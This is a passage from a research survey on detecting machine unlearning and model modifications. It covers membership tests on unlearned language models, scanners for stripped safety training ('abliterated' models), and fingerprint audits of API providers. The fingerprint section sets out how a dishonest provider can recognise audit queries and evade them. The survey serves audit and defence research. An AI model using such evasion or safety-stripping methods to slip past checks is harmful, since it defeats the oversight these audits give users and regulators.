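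To defeat the test, a developer would have to stop unlearning different examples at different moments. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from the unlearning process once its log probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. The log probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling anyway, probably because the model was learning to treat any random string as improbable. When the researchers stopped unlearning, the test was still more than 75% accurate.

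### Outputs before and after deletion

Comparing two versions of a model for this purpose predates the work on language models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, studied classifiers, which assign each input to one of a few categories. They retrained each classifier from scratch without one example, so the unlearning was exact. The attacker trained an attack model on shadow versions to recognise how deleting an example changes the probabilities a classifier gives for it, then applied that model to the probabilities from the original and retrained versions.

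On a decision tree trained on income data, the comparison reached an AUC of 0.89 (0.882 in the detailed results), while ordinary membership inference on the original model scored 0.497. The tree generalised well, scoring 83.4% on new data and 85.3% on its training data, which left the ordinary test little to detect. Since the unlearning was exact, the leak came entirely from comparing the model with its earlier version.

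The 0.89 isn't typical of well-generalised models, though. The attack's AUC was 0.506 on a small neural network trained on the same income data and 0.511 on a convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits, both close to guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision trees are especially vulnerable because deleting one example can change the structure of the tree. Neural networks that had badly overfitted their training images leaked more than the two well-generalised networks, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.88. Deleting many examples at once also made each one harder to detect. For a logistic regression model, the AUC fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when 0.2% of the data was deleted together.

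Later work applied the comparison to text. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) presents an attack that infers whether a text was unlearned using only queries to a language model before and after unlearning. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, such comparisons beat ordinary membership inference on the original model. One of the attacks improved when the attacker saw full probabilities instead of only the predicted label. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, returning only the label reduced the attack to near chance. An attacker with access to both versions may even be able to reconstruct deleted text, as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes for exact unlearning.

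### One rule for all examples, or one for each

Hayes and colleagues mainly argue that researchers had been reassured by weak tests of unlearning. Most earlier evaluations used what they call population tests, which apply a single rule to every example, such as "flag any loss above 3". But some examples are much harder to learn and to unlearn than others, so a loss of 3 may be ordinary for one sentence and very unusual for another.

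Their per-example test, U-LiRA, computes a separate likelihood ratio for each example from shadow models that unlearned it and shadow models that never saw it. On image classifiers, they compared U-LiRA with the best population test they could find, using 256 original models and 10,240 unlearned ones. Without any unlearning, both tests were more than 78% accurate. Against the two strongest unlearning methods, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The population test therefore overstated the protection these methods gave. U-LiRA was still no more than about 65% accurate, so the methods did offer some protection.

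The language-model results were worse for the defence. Besides the random strings, PaLM 2 had memorised 100 prompts and answers containing private information and 100 false or adversarial answers. When Hayes and colleagues made it unlearn these two sets by training on the retained data, the per-example test stayed above 80% accuracy throughout. Its accuracy fell below 80% only for the random strings.

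U-LiRA needs a very well-informed tester. In these experiments, the tester had the data, could reproduce the training and unlearning procedures, and for PaLM 2 used ten models of each kind as references. Hayes and colleagues defend this as a worst-case measure for people who evaluate unlearning but concede that it may be unrealistic as an attack. A customer of a commercial API couldn't run it. Even a tester with all these advantages misclassified 10 of the 100 models that had unlearned one image, although the two distributions for that image were well separated.

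### Retained and unseen examples

Two recent studies of retained data show why it can be misleading to assume that whatever changed between two versions of a model is what the developer removed.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, tested whether an attacker could tell retained examples from ones the model never saw. The attacker asked for the deletion of 5% of the training images and then queried the versions from before and after. For each target image, the attacker computed the change in the model's confidence in the correct label,

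$$\Delta = p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}$$

and compared it with the changes in a few shadow models. Confidence in retained images hardly moved, because the model had memorised them. Confidence in unseen images moved more, although nobody had asked the developer to forget them.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the comparison was 91% to 94% accurate, against 82% to 86% for confidence from either version alone. On SVHN, a set of house numbers, it was 82% accurate, against 69% to 70%. Xue and colleagues tested only image classifiers that had fully memorised their training images, reaching 100% accuracy on them. One classifier also lost 14 points of accuracy on new images after retraining without 5% of the data. This drop is surprisingly large and may have made the test easier. A language model trained on most of its data only once would probably show a smaller contrast.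 Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, reduced the attack's accuracy almost to chance but lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 points.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) posed the three-way problem of sorting examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. The obvious approach performed poorly. It runs an ordinary membership test on the model before and after unlearning, and counts an example as forgotten if it goes from member to non-member. The two tests make separate mistakes, and together they can produce impossible results, such as an example that was not in the training data before deletion but was afterwards.

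Fu and colleagues instead trained a single classifier on features that combine the probabilities from both versions. For an image model trained on TinyImageNet, it sorted 95.6% of examples correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. That experiment used SISA, an unlearning method that trains separate sub-models on parts of the data and retrains only the ones a deletion affects. The study covered five unlearning methods and six data sets, and included one language model. Munis, Sabato and colleagues address the same three-way problem for large language models in *MALTO at SVELA*. Their method uses logits and the model's internal attention patterns, so it needs more than API access.

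Fu and colleagues also conclude that unlearning exposes the retained data. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary membership test on a single version of the model identified 80.27% of retained images as members before unlearning and 90.87% afterwards. But these are true positive rates, and without the matching false positive rates we can't tell how much of the rise came from better accuracy and how much came from the test becoming more likely to label any image a member.

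### FUMA: finding one forgotten question

FUMA (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks) is the most direct experiment on language models. Mou and colleagues built 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B. Most had unlearned a single question and its answer, either about an invented author from the TOFU dataset or about a real public figure from the RWKU dataset. The tester gets an unlearned model and a list of candidate questions, usually five, without their answers, and knows that exactly one of them is the target.

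The paper's abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but all the experiments use gradient difference. Mou and colleagues trained the changes into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original network, whose own weights stay fixed.

The main results come from 101 of the models, with five candidate questions for each. The table gives the share of models for which each test ranked the right question first when the other four could come from any topic.

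| Test | What the tester needs | Right question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 0.200 |
| Highest loss on the question | Probabilities from the unlearned model | 0.198 |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text only | 0.225 |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | Probabilities from the unlearned model | 0.227 |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 0.405 |
| Increase in loss from the original model | Probabilities from both versions | 0.493 |
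| Gradient in the adapter relative to the rest | Weights, with the adapter separate | 0.990 |

A tester who had only the unlearned model's probabilities did no better than guessing. A tester who also had the original model's probabilities succeeded more than twice as often, without access to either model's weights.

An invented set of five questions shows why. The developer has unlearned question C.

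| Question | Loss in the original model | Loss in the unlearned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| D | 2.8 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| E | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |

In the unlearned model, C has only the third-highest loss. B and D were already hard for the model to predict before unlearning, perhaps because they contain unusual names. Subtracting each question's original loss corrects for its difficulty, leaving mostly the effect of unlearning. Hayes and colleagues' per-example test also corrects for difficulty, but it requires more computation because it uses shadow models to estimate what loss to expect for that particular example.

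The difference still picked the wrong question about half the time. One likely reason is that unlearning acts on the probability of the *answer*, which the tester doesn't have. Testers who know the answer can do much better. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured how well a provider with both versions and the original answers could separate the forget set from the retain set. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to question $x$, their score is

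$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This test again uses the increase in loss on a text after unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the same kind of difference, which is near zero when unlearning has not changed the model's behaviour on the text.

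Tiwary and colleagues applied eleven unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. The AUC was 0.999 or higher for eight of the methods, but only 0.623 for gradient ascent. This may be because gradient ascent damaged the retained answers too. The model's score on the retain set had collapsed to 0.278, so a fall in probability no longer distinguished forgotten answers from retained ones. Tiwary and colleagues instead attribute such failures to training objectives that don't act explicitly on the probabilities of the forgotten answers, but gradient ascent acts only on those probabilities. The AUC was also lower on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, averaging about 0.85 and 0.81 for the two parts.

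They also tried other statistics. With a smaller model, gradient difference gave an AUC of 1 for the log-probability gap and 0 for entropy. The entropy result, which they describe as a drop, is also perfect separation but in the opposite direction, so a tester who reversed the rule would be right every time. But the tester would have to know which way entropy moves, and the loss function often doesn't determine that.

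### Why gradients did better

The gradient tests require the model's weights, because the tester computes how strongly each weight would change if the model trained on a candidate question. Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss at the forgotten question and leaves it nearly unchanged at its neighbours, which creates a narrow bump in the loss. The slope is steep near such a bump even where the loss is unremarkable. To check this explanation, they estimated how sharply the loss curves around each question. Before unlearning, the target questions were no different from the others. Afterwards, their curvature was higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which supports the explanation, though the difference is small.

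The 0.990 result depends on comparing the adapter with the rest of the network. The plain gradient test, which averages over all layers, found the right question at a rate of 0.405, somewhat less often than the loss difference did. Using gradients from the adapter alone gave 0.792, and using those from the other layers gave 0.327. Dividing the adapter's gradient by the gradient in the other layers probably works like subtracting the original loss, since the untouched layers show how large a gradient the question would produce even if it had not been unlearned.

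A tester can make this comparison only if the adapter is still separate. Developers can merge an adapter into the main weights before releasing a model, or unlearn by changing all the weights. Mou and colleagues found similar results for adapters of very different sizes and suggest that the attack would also work on full fine-tuning. But every model they tested still had an adapter, and they leave full fine-tuning to future work. For an ordinary open-weight release, the plain gradient score is the safer choice.

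With the adapter available, the attack worked on much longer lists. At 1,000 candidates, it ranked the right question first for 98% of the models, while the better of the two loss tests had fallen to 0%. Another experiment started from all 2,878 questions in RWKU. The attack ranked the 200 public figures by name, then ranked only the questions about the top three, and found the right question for 27 of 30 models. A tester with this access would therefore need only a rough idea of the subject to find what the developer had removed.

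Mou and colleagues conclude that the more thoroughly a model forgets, the easier the unlearning is to detect. In the adapter test, they measured the margin by which the unlearned question outscored the next-highest question. The margin grew nearly sevenfold as unlearning continued, and almost twentyfold when the model unlearned 20 questions about an author instead of one. They caution that the trade-off may not hold for other unlearning methods.

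Shorter training did little to hide the unlearning, which was detectable before the knowledge was gone. With fewer than 600 passes over the target, models often still gave the original answer, yet the adapter test ranked the right question first at every duration tested.

GPT-4's poor score of 0.225 may understate what a reader could detect after more thorough unlearning. The main experiments stopped at 600 passes, which Mou and colleagues chose as the point where answers began to change. In one example from their appendix, a model that was supposed to forget an author's birthplace still correctly named Brussels at 600 passes and switched to Montreal only at 700. GPT-4 had little chance of spotting a forgotten fact in an answer that was still correct.

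Tiwary and colleagues found something similar. They simulated an outsider who sees only the model's responses and scores them for several kinds of abnormality. For a 3-billion-parameter model made to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, the AUC for telling forget-set responses from others ranged from 0.60 to 0.87 across unlearning methods, provided the outsider knew in which direction the scores would differ. Gradient difference, the method used in FUMA, was the easiest to detect, and RMU (which scrambles activations on hazardous text) had an AUC of 0.73.

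None of these experiments used hazardous knowledge. FUMA mostly removes one fact at a time, whereas a safety modification would usually cover a whole subject. The larger margins for 20 questions suggest that broader unlearning leaves a stronger trace, but all 20 were about a single fictitious author.

### When few prompts are protected

FUMA's tester knows that one candidate in the list is the unlearned question and only has to rank the candidates. Someone exploring a real model has to decide about each prompt separately and may not know whether any are protected. If protected prompts are rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms.

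Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and someone runs it on 10,000 prompts of which 10 are protected. It finds 9 of the 10. It also flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500. Of the roughly 509 flagged prompts, fewer than 2% are protected. In general, if a fraction $r$ of the prompts is protected, the share of flagged prompts that really are protected is

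$$\frac{r \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{r \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-r)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The test classifies 95% of the prompts correctly, but a rule that never flagged anything would be right for 99.9% of them. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct. Running the same test again may not help much, because a prompt that looks odd for some unrelated reason will probably look odd again.

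The test still narrows the search from 10,000 prompts to 509. Prior knowledge helps even more. If someone could first pick out 100 prompts that included all 10 protected ones, the same test would flag 9 of the protected prompts and only 4 or 5 others.

The adapter test in FUMA is accurate enough to cope with low base rates. It ranked the right question above 999 others, which implies a false positive rate below about 0.1% in that model, provided the tester knew where to set the threshold. Text-only tests are far less accurate. The outsider in Tiwary and colleagues' study reached an AUC of at most 0.87. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, that would mean a true positive rate of about 48% at a false positive rate of 5%, and about 7% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At the 0.1% rate, the outsider would probably find at most one of the 10 protected prompts, along with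 about 10 false alarms.

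## Telling from ordinary prompts that a model has been modified

Tests on single examples start from a list of texts that a developer might have removed. Someone examining an unfamiliar model may have no such list, and may not know that the developer removed anything. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) report that a simple classifier can detect unlearning with over 90% accuracy from a model's answers to questions unrelated to the forgotten subject. Accuracy is much lower for some models when the classifier has only text.

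### A classifier trained on both versions

The experiments used four instruction-following models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B (the number before each "B" is the size in billions of parameters). The unlearning methods were RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, and NPO, which lowers the probability of forget-set answers. The prompts came from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge; MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects; and UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations. These details and the per-model accuracies given here come from a summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* on the website Paper Notes.

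The researchers gave the same prompts to the original and unlearned versions of a model and labelled each answer with the version that produced it. They then trained a small neural network to predict the label and tested it on new prompts. Half of the training prompts came from WMDP and half from MMLU.

The network received either the text of the answer, which another language model had converted into a vector, or the pre-logit activations. These activations are the vectors that the final layer produces for each token just before the model turns them into logits. The logits are a linear function of these vectors, so an observer with every logit would have much the same information. A customer who gets only the top 20 log probabilities has far less.

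A model unlearned with RMU is easy to detect on hazardous prompts because it often answers them incoherently. Chen, Pal and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure the perplexity of Yi-34B's answers before and after RMU. The perplexity distributions differed clearly on hazardous prompts but looked nearly identical on unrelated ones. In one example, both versions correctly answered "All of the above" to a question about clustering algorithms and gave plausible explanations. Any trace of unlearning in answers like these is too slight for a reader to notice.

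### Text against activations

The table gives the accuracy of the text classifier on models unlearned with RMU. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Training prompts | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Yi-34B | WMDP and MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

On Zephyr-7B, the text classifier was only 54% accurate on MMLU. With pre-logit activations, accuracy on unrelated prompts was generally above 90% for all four models. So for RMU, the headline figure of over 90% mostly applies to an observer who can see inside the model or read its full logits. Chen, Pal and colleagues were more cautious in the June 2025 version of the paper, where they gave that figure for prompts related to the forgotten subject and reported high detectability on unrelated prompts only for large models.

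NPO was much easier to detect. On Zephyr-7B, the text classifier was 99% to 100% accurate on every kind of prompt. According to the summary, this was because the model's answers had become worse overall. Tuning NPO to preserve more of the model's ability might make it harder to detect.

UltraChat is the better test of ordinary use, because the classifier had trained on other MMLU questions but not on UltraChat conversations. Both models in the table were harder to detect on UltraChat. Detection also depends heavily on the choice of training prompts, as the second row shows. A classifier trained only on hazardous prompts learned to recognise RMU's incoherence. Because that incoherence is absent on other prompts, the classifier did little better than guessing on the other two collections.

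Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. It was easier to detect in Yi-34B, but the evidence that size is the cause is weak. Detection accuracy on MMLU prompts rose by 25 points between Zephyr-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are almost the same size. The models come from different families, and each needed its own unlearning run, so either difference could account for much of the pattern.

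A more elaborate classifier made little difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 81.2% on MMLU, about two points better than the simple one. The limit seems to be how much information the text contains.

### Finding the trace with spectral analysis

To see where the trace sits, Chen, Pal and colleagues examined the activations directly. Each answer gives a vector with thousands of numbers at each layer, so thousands of answers form a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which this cloud spreads out most. If the matrix $H$ has one row per answer, after subtraction of the average, then

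$$H = U S V^{\top}$$

and the first column of $V$, written $v_1$, is the direction of greatest spread. Multiplying an answer's vector by $v_1$ reduces it to one number, its position along that direction. The researchers could then plot these numbers for the original and unlearned models and look for a shift.

The shift from NPO was visible in the final layer, while the shift from RMU was visible only earlier in the network, in the parts RMU had altered, such as layer 13 of Yi-34B and layer 7 of Zephyr-7B. On Yi-34B it also appeared in several neighbouring layers, even though the questions came from MMLU and had nothing to do with weapons. RMU's retain term is supposed to keep activations on harmless text close to the original model's, but evidently does so only approximately.

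The classifier succeeded with RMU's final-layer activations even though they showed no shift along the direction of greatest spread. Chen, Pal and colleagues explain this by a curved, low-dimensional structure, which they display with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. But they used the supervised form of UMAP, which takes the labels as input and pulls the two groups apart, so a clean separation in the picture is weak evidence. The direction of greatest spread mostly reflects differences between the questions, so a simpler possible explanation is that the two versions differ along another straight line that the researchers did not plot. The classifier's accuracy on new prompts is better evidence that a trace exists than either plot.

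### What a positive result tells an outsider

The classifier learned from labelled answers by the original and modified versions of a model. Anyone who has both versions and knows which is which already knows that the developer modified one of them. The method is useful to an outsider only if a classifier trained on one model works on another.

Chen, Pal and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on one model's pre-logit activations could detect RMU in other models, and they describe the generalisation as strong. According to the Paper Notes summary, however, classifiers trained on Zephyr, Qwen or Yi transferred reasonably well, but those trained on Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on the others. An outsider would not know in advance whether a classifier would transfer. All four models had unlearned the same kind of material by one of two methods, so the experiments don't show whether a classifier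 would recognise a method it wasn't trained on.

The experiment also doesn't show that the classifier detects unlearning in particular, because every altered model had undergone unlearning and the classifier could only answer "original" or "unlearned". If a developer had fine-tuned the model on legal documents, the classifier might have labeled that version unlearned too. Ruling this out would require a third group of models with ordinary, harmless changes.

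Simple features of style can reveal many changes. *You've Changed* (2025) compares collections of text with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Word count and the share of words longer than six letters helped to tell language models apart. The same approach detected changes in output caused by subtle prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the model's input. A difference in style could therefore come from a new model, a new safeguard or a few extra lines in the prompt.

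Chen, Pal and colleagues' classifier judges one answer at a time, but an auditor needs to judge the model as a whole, and pooling answers can help. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that accumulates evidence prompt by prompt and needs hundreds of prompts to detect a shift in toxicity or translation quality. The auditor sets how large a shift must be to count, and the test controls the rate of false alarms. But pooling removes only random errors. If a classifier mistakes an unmodified model's style for a trace of unlearning, it will repeat that mistake across the pooled answers.

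Correctly detecting that a model has been modified doesn't reveal which inputs are protected. The trace appears on questions about clustering algorithms because it doesn't depend on the forgotten subject, so it gives no clue to what that subject is. Chen, Pal and colleagues treat the search for forgotten data as a separate task, for which they used output statistics such as entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. According to the summary, the accuracy was over 70%. If it is 70% for both forgotten and other prompts, a search for 10 protected prompts among 10,000 would find about 7 and wrongly flag about 3,000.

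### A scanner for missing safety training

Defenders, such as companies that download open-weight models, may want to check that a model's safety training is intact, because many people publish altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) for this purpose. AMS needs the model's weights, and a scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

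AMS relies on the observation that safety training makes a model represent harmful and harmless requests differently. The tool runs 16 pairs of prompts with similar wording, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. At a middle layer, it subtracts the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones, which gives a direction. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

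$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is their typical spread. A separation above 3.5 passes, one between 2.0 and 3.5 triggers a warning, and anything lower is rated critical. The tool repeats the procedure for prompt injection and refusal. An optional second check compares the directions with those of a trusted copy.

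Messenger tested 14 models and also sent each one 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The table shows the separation for harmful content for seven of the models. "Abliterated" is the usual name for models whose weights someone has edited to suppress the internal direction associated with refusal.

| Model | Separation | Result | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
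| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.67 | Pass | 57% |
| The same, abliterated | 3.33 | Warning | 93% |
| The same, with "uncensored" fine-tuning | 5.45 | Pass | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training | 0.69 | Critical | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 4.66 | Pass | 5% |
| The same, abliterated | 4.54 | Pass | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | Critical | 95% |

The separation collapsed in models that had never had safety training or had lost it altogether. Across all 14 models, its correlation with compliance was −0.546, so it accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, was −0.423 and not statistically significant.

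To check the thresholds, Messenger reset them 14 times, each time leaving out one model and then classifying it. The tool put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the right category. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The separation values are also uncertain. When Messenger resampled the prompt pairs, 26 of the 42 intervals (three concepts for each of 14 models) included the pass mark. Messenger warns that single measurements tend to be too high. This is true of the largest ones, but for both models without instruction training, the reported value was slightly below its own interval.

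One of the four errors was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is labelled as an ordinary instruction-trained model but which AMS rated critical. Messenger counts this in the tool's favour because the model complied with 95% of the harmful requests. That is fair if the purpose is to find weak safety training, but the rating would be misleading as evidence that somebody tampered with the model.

The abliterated Gemma model complied with every request but still passed the first check, because its editor had turned the direction between harmful and harmless prompts without bringing the two groups closer together. Messenger reports that the second check catches this model, but the published numbers only partly support that. The check fails a model if its direction's similarity to the trusted one is below 0.8 or if the separation has changed by more than 20%. At the layer where the original Gemma's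 separation was greatest, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, so the model would pass. The similarity fell to 0.70 at some other layers, so whether the second check catches this model seems to depend on which layers the user examines.

Neither check detects the "uncensored" fine-tune of Llama. Its separation and direction both stayed close to the original's at every layer Messenger examined. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but it complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Messenger suggests that the training changed only how the last part of the network turns its representations into words, but did not verify this. Messenger therefore recommends also testing the behavior of any model that passes the checks.

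### Harmless changes and false alarms

Model providers and distributors often change models for reasons unrelated to safety. One common change is quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A test for tampering must either avoid flagging such changes or identify their cause.

AMS coped well in the two cases Messenger tried. Reducing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits per weight lowered its separation for harmful content only from 5.67 to 5.42. Dolphin-2.9, a model trained on data from which refusals had been removed, stayed at 1.32 and so remained critical. More sensitive tests have more trouble. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets up the problem as a choice between two hypotheses, with $\theta_0$ for the weights at the start and $\theta_1$ for the weights later:

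$$H_0: \theta_0 = \theta_1 \qquad H_1: \theta_0 \neq \theta_1$$

$H_1$ covers fine-tuning, quantisation and further reinforcement learning, and the study also counts an edited system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as a change.

Chauvin and colleagues used their log-probability test to check 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. This test also doesn't identify the cause of a change. When the researchers asked some of the providers what had happened, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

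Holding the files doesn't entirely solve the problem. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied quantised files, which other people usually prepare from the developer's original weights. The same conversion can give slightly different files on different computers because they round intermediate results differently. They found that this harmless variation could hide small, evenly scattered alterations to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 14 million in a model with 7 billion. A verifier who had to allow for more kinds of computer would miss more alterations. Their statistics did not detect a targeted edit to the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors.

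Liu and Tsai recommend repeating the conversion exactly and checking that the two files are identical, which removes the need for a statistical threshold. The published information rarely allows this at present. None of the 198 popular model repositories they examined recorded the computing environment used for the conversion. When they supplied two missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor.

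Customers of a remote service can't inspect the model file. One way they can check for changes is to send fingerprints, which are inputs chosen to be unusually sensitive to changes in the model, and compare the answers with those of the original. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, tested five such methods on image classifiers that return only a label. The table shows how often the label changed on fingerprints and on ordinary images after two kinds of modification. The targeted attack was a change meant to make the model misclassify one chosen image.

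| Method | Targeted attack | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 13.2% | 61.0% |
| SDBF | 19.0% | 66.4% |
| SSF | 18.9% | 18.8% |
| PublicCheck | 5.6% | 51.7% |
| MiSentry | 4.5% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary images | 0.9% | 21.1% |

For four of the five methods, quantisation changed far more labels than the attack did. An auditor who saw many changed labels would have good reason to think the provider had altered the model, but no reason to suspect malice. Hoque and colleagues count quantisation as an unauthorised modification, and a customer who paid for the full model might agree. The quantised models ranged from 8 bits per weight down to 4, so the averages include some fairly severe compression.

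Their main result concerns a dishonest provider, who may recognise the fingerprints and answer them with a stored copy of the original model while serving the altered one to everyone else. Let $\Delta$ be the average probability that a modification changes the label of a fingerprint, minus the same probability for an ordinary input. Hoque and colleagues prove that the best possible detector of fingerprints has a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on fingerprints and on ordinary inputs) of at least

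$$\frac{1 + |\Delta|}{2}$$

A provider can make a modified copy of the model, run each incoming query through both versions, and treat any query whose label changes as a fingerprint. This works more often when the fingerprints are more sensitive. For IBSF, $\Delta$ was 0.387, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 69.3%.

Practical detectors did much better, because fingerprints also look unusual in other ways. When the provider knew which method the auditor was using, the average AUC was at least 0.989 for all five methods. After the provider filtered out the queries it recognised, an auditor using MiSentry needed 2,589 queries for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels, and one using IBSF needed about 96,400. With ordinary images, 221 queries were enough. Fingerprints kept their advantage in one combination where the provider had trained its detector on the wrong method.

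Hoque and colleagues also designed fingerprints that were harder to recognise. The labels for these fingerprints changed 7.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% for ordinary images, so the new fingerprints had lost almost all the extra sensitivity they were meant to provide. Ordinary inputs may therefore be the better choice for testing a provider who expects an audit, despite their low sensitivity. Researchers have proposed similar fingerprints for language models, where a provider would have to disguise much more than a single label, but these experiments did not test them.

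## Comparing two versions of the same model

In the FUMA experiments, testers found the forgotten question more often when they subtracted the original model's loss from the unlearned model's loss. This cancelled out the difficulty the question posed to both models. Anyone with an earlier version of a model can make the same kind of comparison using other scores.

### When subtraction helps

Let $d(x)$ be the difficulty of a text $x$, $c(x)$ the effect of the modification on its score, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ the random quirks of each version. Then

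$$s_{\text{before}}(x) = d(x) + \varepsilon_1 \qquad s_{\text{after}}(x) = d(x) + c(x) + \varepsilon_2$$

$$s_{\text{after}}(x) - s_{\text{before}}(x) = c(x) + \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$$

Subtraction removes the variation in difficulty but adds the reference model's quirks, so it helps only if difficulty varies more across texts than the quirks do. Suppose that difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, each model's quirks have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the modification adds 0.5 to the score. The change is about 3.5 standard deviations in the difference between the models, but only half a standard deviation in the modified model alone, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. A fine-tuned model starts from its predecessor's weights, so the two share most of their quirks, and those that remain after subtraction are small. Two models trained separately from random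 starting weights differ in many ways unrelated to their data, which makes one a less useful reference for the other.

Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, made the first systematic study of what two versions of a language model reveal together. For a phrase $t_1, \dots, t_n$ they define a differential score, which adds up how much more probable each token has become:

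$$\mathrm{DS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\, p_{\text{new}}(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - p_{\text{old}}(t_i \mid t_{<i}) \,\right]$$

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 25,000 tokens from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics added. They searched for phrases starting with "Turkey" that had high differential scores. The second-ranked phrase occurred six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. It was not among the first 10,000 results of an equivalent search using only the updated model.

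The same comparison, with the two versions swapped, works when a developer deletes data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that honouring a request to delete someone's data can therefore expose that data if the old model is still in circulation.

### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

The 2019 search looked for phrases from the new data itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that an observer can usually learn what a narrowly fine-tuned model was trained on from text unrelated to the subject of that training.

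They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and looked at the activations halfway through the network. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference over all the texts:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\right]$$

If fine-tuning on cake recipes affected only text about cakes, this average would contain little of interest. The researchers examined it with existing tools that translate an activation vector into the words it most resembles. One model had been fine-tuned only on lists of numbers, which were generated in a way that gave it a preference for cats. The words for its average difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

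The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven original models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on invented facts, some on bad medical or financial advice, and some to play a game in which they had to hide a word. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the 20 top words were relevant to the training. Minder and colleagues then gave the results to GPT-5, let it put five questions to both versions, and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified the broad purpose for 30 of the 33 models (91%). Without the activation results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

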